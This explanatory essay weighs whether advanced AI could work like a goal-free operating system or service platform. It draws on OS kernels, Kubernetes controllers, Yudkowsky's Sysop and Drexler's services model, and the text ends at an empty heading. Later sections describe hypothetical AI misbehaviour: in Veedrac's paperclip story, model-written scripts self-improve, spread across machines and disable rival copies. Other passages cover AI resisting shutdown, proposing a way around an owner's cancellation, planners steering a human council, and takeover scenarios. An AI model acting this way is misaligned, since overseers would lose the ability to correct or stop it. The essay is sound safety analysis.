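# The operating-system analogy for AI without goals

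## What operating systems and reconciliation controllers do

The operating-system analogy comes from the debate about how to build advanced artificial intelligence safely. Much of the worry is that a very capable program pursuing its own goal might resist correction or take resources that people need, because both would help it reach that goal. Some writers answer that a capable system does not need to have such a goal. A computer's operating system has nearly complete power over the machine, yet few people would describe it as pursuing a goal. Advanced AI could perhaps work the same way, enforcing rules, sharing out resources and answering requests, while pursuing nothing between requests.

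Critics reply that any system useful enough to matter already optimizes something. Others think the kind of optimization matters more than its presence. Few authors on any side explicitly compare AI to an operating system. More often, a proposed design just has a similar structure. Either way, the comparison depends on how ordinary software behaves, mainly operating systems, which manage one machine, and cluster managers, which do a similar job for many machines.

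### The three jobs of an operating system

An operating system shares a machine's processor, memory and devices among programs and enforces the rules between them. Its core, the kernel, has full access to the hardware, and every other program must go through the kernel to reach a disk or a network. *Operating Systems* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2018), a free university textbook, covers how this works in detail. For the analogy, it helps to divide an operating system's work into keeping invariants, allocating resources and serving requests.

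An invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment. The usual example is that no program reads another's memory. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Operating Systems* demonstrates this with a small program that reserves a piece of memory, prints its address, and then adds one to the number stored there every second. When two copies run at once, both print the same address, yet each counts 1, 2, 3, 4 undisturbed. This works because the address is virtual. The operating system maps each program's addresses onto its own part of physical memory, so the same address leads to two different places. Every access is either legal or illegal. If a program tries an address it has no right to, the hardware transfers control to the kernel, which will most likely terminate the program.

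The kernel must also enforce the rule when programs pass it addresses as part of their requests ("write out the data stored here"), because the kernel can read all of memory. *Mechanism*, the chapter on sharing the processor, points out that a kernel that failed to check those addresses would let one program read the memory of any other. Hardware does not guarantee the rule automatically. DOS, Microsoft's early system for personal computers, had no memory protection, so a single badly written application could overwrite anything.

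Processor time is the standard example of allocation. On a machine with one processor, the kernel does not run while an application is running, so it cannot stop the application. Early Macintosh systems relied on applications to hand the processor back, and when one got stuck in an infinite loop, the user had to reboot. Modern systems use a hardware timer that interrupts the running program every few milliseconds and starts a kernel routine. The scheduler, the component that decides which work runs where and when, then either lets the program continue or picks another. To switch programs, the kernel saves the contents of the processor's registers, loads those of the next program and resumes it where it left off.

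The timer and the switch work the same way whichever program runs next. Choosing that program is a separate matter, which the textbook calls policy. The textbook doesn't set a single aim for policy; it says an operating system may manage resources "efficiently or fairly or indeed with many other possible goals in mind".

A program that needs to read a file must go through the kernel, because ordinary programs run in user mode, in which the processor blocks any instruction that would operate the disk. The program puts the number of the service it needs in an agreed location, adds the details, and executes a special instruction called a trap. The trap switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an address that the kernel set when the machine started. The program cannot choose this address, since it could then skip a permission check by jumping to the code just after it. The kernel looks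 up the number, checks the details and the permissions, fetches the data, and returns control to the program in user mode.

On a single processor, the kernel runs only when a request, an illegal operation, a timer tick or a device signal hands it control. This makes the operating system look like a model for AI that waits for requests. But the system doesn't always carry out a request immediately. Most file systems delay writes so they can combine them into larger batches, which is faster, so handling what looks like a simple request can also involve a decision about performance.

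### Kubernetes: a stored description and many small loops

Kubernetes, which Google announced in 2014, is open-source software for running programs across a cluster of machines. Its users mostly describe how the cluster should be, for instance that three copies of a web server should be running, rather than giving orders such as "start this program on machine 7". Kubernetes stores this description, which is called the desired state.

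A stored object typically has two parts, a specification ("spec") that holds the desired state and a status that records what the software has observed. In *The feedback loops behind Kubernetes*, Arslan, an engineer who has built such systems for years, explains both in terms of control engineering. The spec is the set-point, the value at which a controller holds some quantity, and the status is the measurement. The spec belongs to whoever created the object, whether a person or another controller. Arslan insists that, with a handful of exceptions, a controller should never write its own set-point.

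Reconciliation controllers are programs that repeatedly compare the actual state with the desired state and act to reduce the difference. *Controllers*, a page of the official Kubernetes documentation, compares them to a thermostat, which turns equipment on or off to bring a room closer to the set temperature. Kubernetes has many controllers, each fairly simple and responsible for one aspect of the cluster. Most of them change records through a central gateway, the API server, rather than starting programs themselves. Other components react to the changed records. One of these is the scheduler, which is separate from the controllers that create the work it places.

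The parts work together to repair failures. Suppose a user has requested three copies of a program, and they are running on machines A, B and C when C loses power.

1. An agent on every machine, the kubelet, reports to the API server every few seconds. The reports from C stop, and the control software marks the machine as failed.
2. The controller responsible for the number of copies reads the spec, which gives three, and counts the working copies. There are two.
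3. Through the API server it creates a record for one more copy. (Kubernetes' word for the unit is a Pod.) Nothing has started yet, and the field for the machine's name is empty.
4. The scheduler finds a Pod without a machine. It rules out the machines that cannot run it, scores the rest, and writes the name of the best one, say D, into the empty field.
5. The kubelet on D finds a Pod assigned to its machine but not running, and starts it.
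6. On its next pass the controller counts three copies and does nothing.

No component in this chain contains a plan for recovering from a power failure. The controller would have done the same if somebody had deleted the third copy by mistake, or if the user had raised the number from two to three. Only the scheduler, in step 4, ranks alternatives.

Controllers deliberately ignore what caused a change, and this makes the design robust. Arslan compares it with a controller that acts on events. Suppose a user raises the number of copies from one to three, and the controller receives the message "add two". If the message is lost in a crash, the cluster stays at one copy and nothing corrects it. If the message arrives twice, the cluster ends up with five. A controller that reads the current state has neither problem. It sees that the spec lists three copies and only one exists, so it creates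 two. If it was down when the spec changed, it makes the same comparison after it restarts. Kubernetes does use events, but only to prompt a controller to check the state again. The standard function for writing a controller receives an object's name and no information about what changed.

A controller's corrections are only as accurate as its reading of the cluster. For speed, controllers usually read from a local cache of the cluster's records, which lags slightly behind their own changes. Suppose a controller finds one copy of a program where there should be three, and creates two more. If it checks again too soon, it may still count one and create another two. The built-in controller that manages these copies prevents this by tracking the ones it is creating and waiting until they appear in the cache.

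Machines fail and users change their minds, and Kubernetes' developers write that a cluster may never reach a stable state. They consider this acceptable as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes.

### A controller that computes its response

Counting to three is about as simple as control gets. The horizontal autoscaler has to work out *how many* copies there should be. Its user sets a target for some measure of load, such as 60% average processor use (as a share of what each copy has reserved), and by default the autoscaler takes a reading every 15 seconds. The formula, from Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, is:

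new copies = current copies × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up

If four copies are running at 90% load and the target is 60%, the autoscaler calculates that it needs 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6 copies. Four copies at 90% carry 360 points of load, which is 60 each for six copies. This assumes that the total load will stay the same and spread evenly across all six. The autoscaler adds two copies without testing that assumption, then measures the load again.

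Several rules keep the autoscaler from overreacting. If the measured load is within 10% of the target, it doesn't change the number of copies, so four copies at 65% stay four. When shrinking the group, it uses the highest number it has recommended in the past five minutes. If a copy's reading is missing, it fills in a value that makes the change smaller, counting the copy as idle if the group is about to grow and as exactly on target if the group is about to shrink. The user can also set a minimum and maximum number of copies, which are 1 and 10 in Kubernetes' *HorizontalPodAutoscaler Walkthrough*.

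The autoscaler doesn't start programs either. It changes the number of copies in another object's spec, and the controllers below it add or remove copies to match. One controller's output becomes the next one's set-point, but a person still sets the 60% target at the top. The formula gives one number for each measure of load, and if the user sets targets for several measures, the autoscaler uses the largest number. It also compares sizes when it looks back over the past five minutes, again only to find the largest. It does not choose a size by predicting how the group would perform at each one.

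### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) divided the properties required of such systems into two classes. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In his running example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. The safety requirement is that the number of messages *n* always satisfies 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b*, where *b* is the buffer's capacity. He proves this by showing that it follows from a stronger condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. The requirement still holds if both processes stop forever, so a program can be safe in this sense without doing anything, and liveness has to be stated separately.

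Every invariant is a safety property, and adding extra variables to a program can turn any safety property into an invariant, as Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally defined liveness, the second half of the distinction. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property *P* as the set of acceptable executions. *P* is a safety property if every execution outside *P* has an identifiable point after which no continuation can bring it back into *P*. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation that lies in *P*, so the good thing can still happen however badly the execution starts.

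They also proved that every property *P* is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let *S* be the smallest safety property that contains *P*, and let *L* contain every execution except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. The intersection of *S* and *L* is then *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in *L*. If one had none, all its continuations would be in *S* but not in *P*, and removing them from *S* would leave a smaller safety property that still contains *P*, which contradicts the definition of *S*.

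Memory protection is a safety property, while "every request to read a file eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. Kubernetes cannot keep "three copies are running" as an invariant, since a power failure breaks it before any software can respond. Its controller offers something closer to liveness. Whenever the count drops below three, it eventually returns to three, provided that machines with room remain and the failures let up for long enough. Allocation rules can be either kind of property. Alpern and Schneider class guaranteed service as liveness and first-come-first-served as safety, because the latter forbids serving a later request before an earlier one.

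Both kinds of property only separate acceptable executions from unacceptable ones, so they can't be used to specify that one acceptable execution is better than another.

### Optimization and goals

Ranking involves optimization, which means choosing, or moving toward, options that score well on an objective function, a rule that gives each option a number. The optimization is explicit when the system computes the scores, as the Kubernetes scheduler does for machines, and "as-if" when only an observer can supply the objective.

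A system is goal-directed if it selects actions for their predicted effect on an outcome and changes them when obstacles appear. The clearest case is a planner, which predicts the results of several courses of action and picks among them. The controller that counts copies only partly meets this definition. It keeps trying to close the gap between the actual and desired number of copies after every setback, but it doesn't predict the effects of its actions. Other definitions of a goal would classify some systems differently.

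An operating system can do simple versions of three jobs without an objective. It can check a memory access against a rule, hand out processor time in order of arrival, and answer each request to read a file as it stands. A designer who cares about speed or fairness will soon want more than order-of-arrival scheduling, and may also want the system to reorganize its work so that it answers read requests faster. Both changes introduce an objective, such as speed or fairness.

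## The case for building advanced AI as a service platform

The comparison between AI and an operating system is at least twenty-five years old. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the operating system's role to a superintelligence whose goal was to do good. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, later proposed getting general capability from many limited services, none of which needs a goal beyond its own task.

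### The Sysop Scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on how to build AI that helps people. By "Friendly" AI he meant AI that benefits people and does not harm them. He expected a Friendly AI to improve itself far beyond human ability, and he guessed that it would then become a Sysop (computing slang for "system operator") and act as "one underlying operating system for the Solar System".

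Under a Sysop, people would act on the physical world through an interface, much as programs access a disk through the kernel. They could do anything they liked with the matter they controlled, but if someone tried to turn theirs into a laser aimed at your house, the interface would return an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to argue that a system with unlimited power over matter need not meddle in anyone's life.

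Yudkowsky himself compared the Sysop to an operating system, and his comparison included an error message. His scenario contains invariants, allocation and requests, though he did not divide the Sysop's work that way. The invariant is that nobody harms another person without that person's consent. For allocation, he suggested giving each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the Solar System. Because people who could copy themselves might impoverish humanity within seconds, he also suggested that every new citizen should start with a minimum amount of matter, energy or computing power, taken from an existing share. Within those limits, the Sysop would let people do what they wanted. Communities might run their own "Sysop skins", virtual operating systems with local rules, though Yudkowsky doubted that the real future would look so familiar.

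Yudkowsky wanted one system, a Sysop, underneath everything to prevent two problems he saw in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where minds running on computers live in separate communities, each with its own operating system. If attack is easier than defense, a single aggressive superintelligence can absorb everyone who lacks protection. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards from a deck, where the ace of spades comes up sooner or later. If defense is easier, outsiders can't rescue the members of a community whose rulers torture them.

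People on the mailing lists where Yudkowsky discussed the idea asked what would keep the Sysop itself from going wrong. One of them, Jim Fehlinger, wondered whether it might change unpredictably over a very long time unless its makers had programmed it to shut down. In his March 2001 reply, *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky rejected the word "programmed". A Sysop, he wrote, is "a Friendly superintelligence that has decided Friendliness is best served" by the arrangement, and it would stop being a Sysop if circumstances changed enough. For example, he wrote, if a catastrophe meant that keeping everyone inside the system would cause extinction, the superintelligence would let people leave, even though torture might then return to the universe. He added that a Friendly superintelligence would never adopt the arrangement if it was unnecessary to begin with.

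The Sysop behaves like an operating system because of its motives. It is fully goal-directed, because it chooses the role for its predicted effects and would drop it if the prediction changed. Its rule against harm is also weaker in one respect than a kernel's memory protection. The Sysop enforces its rule only as long as doing so serves a further aim, while a kernel enforces memory protection regardless of whether a program might do good by reading another program's memory.

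In December 2001, the writer Damien Broderick suggested other names for the Sysop, such as Custodian and Steward, and called the whole idea rather offensive. Yudkowsky replied in *Re: The Politics of Dancing* that these names carried over human ideas about chiefs and political authority. He argued that in a mind that evolution had not shaped, "superintelligent motivations can be just as solid and impartial as physical law". He compared the Sysop with Gordon Worley's "Unix Scenario", in which "root" (the all-powerful account on a Unix computer) is not a conscious process, and the rules hold without a mind enforcing them. Worley's version is much closer to the idea of AI without goals. Yudkowsky thought people would find it easier to accept, but he also thought it less plausible and put off explaining why.

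He then asked what difference it makes whether a rule against harm holds because a mind enforces it or because the low-level rules forbid the act. For someone living under the rule, it matters only if the designers have made a mistake. If they gave the Sysop a slightly wrong motive, every rule it enforces is in doubt, because they all depend on that motive. A mistake in a fixed rule does damage only where that rule applies, but nothing in the system will notice the mistake and correct it.

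### Many services in place of one mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a model of advanced AI called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service is a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. In a talk with the same title, Drexler (2018) said that services do something in "bounded time with bounded resources". Writers on the subject had mostly imagined an "AGI agent" (artificial general intelligence) instead, a single system that improves itself and pursues goals in the world.

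General capability in this model comes from the service of developing new services. Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new type of scan. One service clarifies the request with the doctors. Others suggest designs, train a model, and test it, and further services monitor and upgrade the product after delivery. The scan reader cannot develop AI, and no component needs every skill, but together the services can meet almost any request for a new skill. Drexler wrote that Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) gets from its comprehensive range of services the generality that the "G" in AGI refers to.

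This also covers the case that worried people most, in which AI speeds up its own development. AI research consists of tasks, such as designing networks and building tests. If AI can take over human tasks one after another, it can take over these as well, and progress accelerates. This process doesn't require a system that rewrites itself. Developers can collect data from many copies of a product, train a better version centrally, and test it before release, and each released version can stay fixed. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, whose developers can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, far more than any one car could drive.

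His favorite example of a capable service is translation. A translator repeatedly takes in text and returns text. Knowing more history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations, so a superb translator might know more about the world than any person. Yet it has no stake in anything outside the text it is working on, and calling it an agent does not help explain its behavior.

Drexler expected strong optimization to reinforce this narrowness, much as designing a car for racing leaves no room for a busload of passengers. If developers optimize a translator for both quality and low computation, they will strip out whatever does not help it translate. This argument assumes that keeping unrelated skills takes substantial extra computation. Developers of language models have since found that one broad model can translate, write software and draft plans, so narrowness no longer looks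 like the natural result of good engineering. This finding weakens the race car comparison more than it weakens the example of the knowledgeable translator, because Drexler needed only the translator's task to be limited, not its knowledge.

One objection is that a large enough collection of capable services would amount to a single agent. It often appeals to a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Drexler replied that these conditions are easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because neither can make inconsistent choices. The theorem also doesn't carry over from the parts to the whole, since a group of rational agents need not maximize any utility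 function. One service can propose a plan while a rival looks for flaws in it, and a client can consult either without the other. This separation makes the arrangement useful, and treating the pair as one agent ignores it.

CAIS allows for agents, and Drexler counted a self-driving car, which plans and acts, as one. He treated agents as products that services build for limited tasks. But he wrote that "there is no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents," and that a full range of services would include the service of building dangerous agents. Because so many people want to build AGI, he expected someone to do it "unless actively prevented". He also warned that services might interact in ways that produce agent-like behavior nobody intended, that criminals could use services, and that companies could make products people find hard to stop using.

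### What training selects for

Drexler's later writing gives a reason to expect AI to behave like a service. He summarizes it in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, on his newsletter AI Prospects: "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." He makes the full argument in *The Resource Frame*, an AI Prospects essay revised in January 2026. There he contrasts a "creature frame", in which people expect any intelligent system to have its own goals and protect itself, with a "resource frame", in which intelligence is something people can shape and direct.

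The argument starts with how animals and AI systems are selected. Evolution acts on whole organisms, and an organism that fails to keep itself alive leaves no descendants, so every mental ability in animals developed to serve survival and reproduction. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on a set of tasks. Researchers choose architectures, training methods and data by how well the resulting systems perform. Neither process selects systems for their ability to keep themselves running.

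Drexler concludes that current AI systems have "responsive agency", meaning that "they apply intelligence to tasks when prompted or given a role". Much of what an organism must do is optional for such systems. People can copy an AI system, so it need not reproduce. Developers can update it from outside, so it need not modify itself. It can start when someone needs it and stop afterward. Unlike an animal, which must seek food, it can respond without ever initiating anything.

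An operating system already has most of these properties, although the comparison is not Drexler's. A kernel on a single processor runs only when control is transferred to it, and a user can replace it with a new version without resistance.

Longer tasks will require AI systems to remember more, and Drexler accepts that some continuity will be valuable. He distinguishes continuity of knowledge from continuity of an individual. In what he calls fleet learning, many copies of a system pool their experience and receive the same updates. Any copy can disappear without loss to the others, so the fleet can keep its skills without any copy having a drive to preserve itself.

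Drexler names several ways a drive to survive could appear even though training does not directly reward survival. Language models learn from text by people who want to live, gain power and carry out long plans, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, can also produce goal-directed behavior, as can an architecture that stores goals and keeps returning to them. Drexler calls the result "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. He argues that a learned pattern is easier to change than a drive around which a whole organism has evolved. This claim about how trained systems respond to correction is plausible, but he supports it with reasoning rather than experiments.

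Drexler's own comparison with domestic animals shows why the question matters. He thinks AI developers select for usefulness and for pleasing people, much as people bred dogs for work and companionship. But breeders started with wolves, and selection for obedience has never produced a dog that doesn't mind starving. Language models similarly start from human writing, and we can't determine from the theory of selection how deeply it shapes them.

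The standard prediction is that almost any long-term goal leads a system to protect itself and gather resources. Drexler holds that this applies only to systems that act on such goals. He worries more about AI that succeeds at what people selected it to do. For example, social media algorithms that work as intended already hold people's attention in ways that harm them.

### Planning, choice, execution and assessment

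A service that answers one request at a time seems a poor way to carry out a project lasting years. Drexler's solution is to divide the work as large organizations do, in what he calls a Structured Agency Architecture. Take a city that needs protection from floods:

1. Planning systems produce several designs, and other systems criticize them and estimate their costs. The designs are documents, and producing one commits nobody to anything.
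2. The city council picks a design, or sends them all back for revision.
3. Execution systems carry out separate parts of the work, such as ordering steel or scheduling crews. Each has its own budget and permissions.
4. Assessment systems compare the results with the plan and report to everyone involved, and the council can revise its decision.

In this arrangement, the council holds the goal of protecting the city and pursues it from start to finish, so no AI component has to. Drexler argues that every component can therefore be as intelligent as its makers can make it. He limits the execution systems by giving them "scopes bounded in authority and resources, not capability". These limits are a stronger basis than the race car because they can still apply if broad models are cheap. Developers can use the same model to plan and to order steel, and still deny the copy that orders steel access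 to the city's bank account.

In 2018 he applied the same reasoning to war, which he picked as a hard case. AI might control tactics, where speed matters, but commanders would want to keep control of strategy. They would ask for options with different trade-offs between military effect, civilian deaths and international opinion.

The arrangement depends heavily on the choice in step 2. If developers train a planner on projects' final outcomes, they favor planners that steer the council toward a particular option. Drexler discussed this problem in 2019 and proposed training the planner to predict what would follow from each option, so that its score doesn't depend on the council's decision. He added that competition could still reward systems whose advice is merely appealing. A council that always accepts the first option has also given up its role, even if the design still assigns it the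 decision.

Drexler compares his design to business organizations and to client/server software, in which one program requests work from another. Matching the design to the three jobs of an operating system is therefore an interpretation from outside his work, and the design matches some of those jobs better than others.

- Serving requests is the center of both versions. The 2019 services answer clients, and responsive agency describes a system that waits for a request.
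- Allocation has a place, but a smaller one. In 2019 Drexler listed control over computing resources among the ways to constrain AI components, and the execution systems of 2026 have limited resources. He does not describe a scheduler that would divide scarce computing power among thousands of competing services.
- Invariants are the weakest match. "No execution system exceeds its permissions" is an invariant, and something has to enforce it against components that may be very capable. In an ordinary computer that is the kernel's job. Drexler specifies the limits and says much less about what sits underneath to enforce them.

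Kubernetes resembles the four-part division more closely than a single machine's operating system does, because it also separates the user's choice from the components that carry it out. But its controllers automatically correct any departure from the desired state, while Drexler would send important ones back to people.

He writes that the architecture "supports risk reduction, not elimination", and the essay leaves out detailed designs for different scales and failures. He says he is not claiming that capable AI systems are "automatically safe" ("safety requires deliberate design"), that AI systems cannot behave in goal-directed ways ("they can and do"), or that AI development poses no risks.

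### Whether one workable design is enough

Drexler also argues that his critics have the harder case to prove. He says the creature frame depends on a universal claim, that "for all sufficiently capable AI, dangerous autonomous agency emerges". He says he can refute it by showing only that "there exist architectures and development paths under which capable systems remain bounded and steerable".

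The argument is logically correct and a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence *must* bring dangerous goals with it, but it depends on the example actually existing. Current systems show that responsive agency works at current levels of ability, while Drexler maintains that it remains viable at every level. Scott Alexander raised doubts about this in his Slate Star Codex review of the 2019 report. Some tasks, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to need broad common sense. Developers might get that by training systems in simulated worlds, which could produce agents more readily than services. Alexander also pointed out that thinking itself involves choices, such as which book to read or which part of a problem to tackle first, and he wondered whether systems that make such choices in pursuit of a goal would eventually outperform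 the rest. He came to no firm conclusion, and Drexler's reply to the first doubt is that even broad reasoning can be a service.

A larger difficulty is that many critics don't need the universal claim. They can grant that a safe design exists and say that somebody will build a dangerous one as well. That is also an existence claim, so anyone who wants to conclude that the world is safe must show that *every* powerful system people build is either harmless or contained.

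Yudkowsky's deck of cards, in which the bad card is a dangerous agent, is an early form of this point. If each new powerful system independently has a 1% chance of being a dangerous agent, the chance that *n* systems include none is 0.99 to the power *n*. That is about 37% for 100 systems and below 1% for 500. The 1% is invented, and real projects are not independent because they share methods and mistakes. But unless the chance per system falls toward zero, a good design that only some developers use just delays the first dangerous agent.

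Drexler himself predicted that someone would build AGI unless others prevented it, but he argues that services would come first. In 2019 he wrote that a world that already had superintelligent help with security "need not be vulnerable to subsequent takeover by superintelligent agents". Alexander's review describes services that detect rogue agents, plan against them and design weapons to fight them. Drexler also thinks a takeover is harder than people assume. He argues that it would include overthrowing the government of China at the first attempt, against surveillance and AI of unknown strength, and that an intelligent planner, if asked, would advise against it.

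On this view, one workable design does help, because it can be used to defend against the others. But this requires two further assumptions that the burden-of-proof argument does not establish: services must reach a high level of capability before dangerous agents do, and defense must be able to hold against attack. Yudkowsky wrote in 2001 that the second could go either way.

The defense would also be an unusual service because, unlike a translation system that can wait for the next text, it would have to watch for rogue agents constantly and act before anyone asks, perhaps against people who never agreed to its rules. Drexler could still divide the work, with one component detecting attacks, people deciding how to respond, and another component responding within fixed limits, as long as attacks leave people time to decide. Faster attacks would force the defenders to hand over more of that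 decision to the system in advance, which would bring the service closer to doing the Sysop's job.

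## The case that any useful system already optimizes

Drexler separates ability from goals, arguing that a service can be excellent at its task without having goals beyond it. Some critics accept this but say it doesn't help much. They argue that a system is useful because its outputs produce results, and that for many results the most effective output is one that causes something else to pursue them.

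### A question about paperclips

Veedrac (2022), a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong, makes the argument through a story in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. A developer who knows the usual worries about AI has built a language model that seems to avoid them all. It answers questions because training shaped it to, and it has no side goal of getting better at answering. It keeps no memory between passes through its network, and each pass allows about as much thinking as a person does in ten seconds. It has no information about what day it is or whom it works for.

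The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it returns a shell script, a short list of commands for a computer to run. The script would do three things:

1. Ask the model for a list of ideas for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow.
2. For each idea, ask a fresh copy of the model for code that carries it out.
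3. Run each piece of code at once, with nobody checking it.

The script is a crude agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model writes it without any hidden motive, and the only information it needs is that language models can turn ideas into simple programs. The model does not have the command that would call it, so it fills in a plausible one.

In one ending of the story, the developer reads the script, sees that it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and doesn't run it. In the other, the developer runs it. The script may crash or just buy too many paperclips. But one copy of the model may also infer from its instructions that it belongs to a larger effort with poor coordination, and suggest telling later copies how much time remains. To do that, its code has to build an improved version of the program that called it. The rebuilt programs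 then improve themselves and spread to other machines. One branch starts keeping its results in a database, becomes better organized than the rest, and shuts them down. By then a growing system is pursuing paperclips, even though the model inside it never had that goal.

Veedrac argues that the danger lies in how strongly a system's outputs have been selected for producing a result, which in the story was done by training. Agents are effective tools, so strong enough selection for results tends to find them. Veedrac uses "optimality" to mean how good the outputs are, which is why optimality is the tiger in the title and agents are only the teeth.

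A toy calculation shows how considering more plans can make a program more likely to return a dangerous one, even if it has no motive. Suppose a program draws some plans at random and returns the one that would produce the most paperclips. One plan in a thousand starts an uncontrolled agent, and each of those plans would produce more paperclips than any harmless one. If the program draws 10 plans, it returns a dangerous one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100%.

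These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that dangerous plans score highest, which is false for many requests. The best French translation of a sentence, for example, doesn't start an agent. A request to read a file has only one correct answer, so a kernel has nothing to select. Veedrac's argument applies to open requests, which name a result and leave the means to the system. A platform could refuse those, but then it couldn't help a city decide how to protect itself from floods.

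It is hard to make an open request safe by narrowing it. When the developer in the story forbids the model to call itself, it recommends using a different model. The developer then asks only for advice on running a paperclip factory, and the model helps invent self-replicating nanotechnology, which anyone with the right instructions could use to kill everybody. When the developer limits it to improving existing technology, computers improve so much that somebody else builds a dangerous AI. By this point the argument is about powerful technology in general, and it would apply equally to a superb team of human engineers.

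Veedrac concedes that the developer would find it harder not to run the script if an intelligent agent were trying to get it run. The absence of motive therefore provides some safety, as long as a person reads the output and is willing to reject it. In practice people often accept it, and by 2023 they were already using programs such as AutoGPT, which repeatedly call a language model and carry out its suggestions, much as the script would.

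A commenter on the post objected that it treats agency as independent of optimization power, which the commenter thought was clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two. If the commenter is right, Veedrac's starting point, a very capable model with no agency, may be impossible. That would weaken the platform view more than Veedrac's argument, because Drexler's position depends on such models existing.

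### Wanting as a pattern of behavior

Veedrac's model answers in one step, but much of the work people would like AI to do takes months. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), argues that long tasks require something like wanting.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Soares says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviorist sense if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the AI. Nobody says that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

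Suppose an AI has to get a power station built, but a supplier goes bankrupt, the ground turns out to be too soft, and a permit arrives late. If the AI changed its target after each surprise, the station would never be finished. An AI that reliably completes such projects must keep pursuing the same target, whatever gets in the way. Soares concludes that completing long tasks and wanting things, in his sense, are more or less the same thing, and that both come in degrees. He calls the point almost tautological.

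His second claim, for which he says he gives even less argument, is that the target need not be the one the developers had in mind. Evolution favored humans who left descendants, but humans wanted good food, warmth and admiring friends. Pursuing those things led to descendants for a long time, until humans invented birth control. If training leaves an AI with similar substitutes for the intended target, its makers may notice only after it has become very good at getting around obstacles, including their attempts to shut it down.

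The first claim has a little experimental support. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) started from the hypothesis that long tasks depend on simpler abilities, such as persistence and adaptability, and introduced small tests of them. Scores on an adaptability test borrowed from developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This fits Soares's account, but stronger models do better at most things, so two tests can correlate without one ability causing the other. Adapting well to an assigned task is also different from continuing it when asked to stop.

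Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made that difference central to his reply in the comments on Soares's post. Suppose a system is good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" Christiano's test is to ask it about Y instead. If it still works toward X, it wants X in the sense that should worry people. If it switches to Y, it merely knows how actions lead to consequences, and its users can change its target by changing the prompt. He accused Soares of relying on two meanings of "want". In the first, any setup that completes a long task wanted to complete it, by definition. Wanting in that sense doesn't imply wanting in the second, in which a system that wants something will undermine its makers' tests.

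Another commenter answered with an older argument by Soares about "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can't write out a complete plan for a long project, because the plan would have to cover every way things might turn out. If each experiment in a research program has ten possible results, a plan for twelve experiments has a trillion branches. The oracle can report failure, which is useless, recommend running a reasoning system that reacts to events as they happen, or ask for each new observation and return one action at a time. In the last two cases, something is steering the project in real time, and it needs to be safe whether or not people call it an oracle.

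Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, saw nothing wrong with the last arrangement. Users can ask at every step which action would be best now. In his example, an AI works toward a six-month objective, and a human rates each hour of its actions by how good they look for that objective. Training on those ratings teaches the AI to take actions that look good to the human, but does much less to make it pursue the six-month outcome itself. Greenblatt accepted that such a system might perform worse than one trained on final results, but he thought it was an open question how much worse. Training on final results has a drawback too, since the developer has to wait for them.

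A program that asks a language model the same question after every change works much like a Kubernetes controller. The question contains the target, just as the controller's spec contains the number of copies to run, and the model never sets its own target. The model can therefore have no preference among outcomes while the program around it steers toward one. Greenblatt pointed out that people wrote the loop that keeps returning to the target and can read its code, while the model, which they don't understand, shows no sign of long-term goals. He said this would stop being true under certain conditions, such as reinforcement learning so heavy that most of an agent's ability came from being rewarded for results. Developers have since moved in that direction, so his argument is less reassuring today than it was in 2023.

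Christiano and Greenblatt are more convincing about the model. Soares's reasoning shows that something has to keep track of the target, but not that it has to be the trained network. However, Christiano and Greenblatt's reply mainly addresses the risk of aims that nobody chose. Suppose a program prompts an indifferent model every hour to propose whatever will get the power station finished soonest. If the owner has announced that the project will be canceled, the cancellation is an obstacle to finishing, and a model that answers literally may propose a way around the owner. The owner could fix this by changing the prompt, if they still control it.

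A reviewer who later voted against including Soares's post in a "best of 2023" selection wrote that language models don't try hard to accomplish long tasks on their own, which is good news for people worried about safety but also a defect that investors are paying to remove. The reviewer also listed possible solutions that Soares hadn't discussed. An AI might want to finish a task but, as people can, want even more strongly to act with integrity. Developers might design its desires so that they never make betrayal look attractive. Or people could decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals by themselves, despite the commercial pressure.

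### Why many goals lead to the same means

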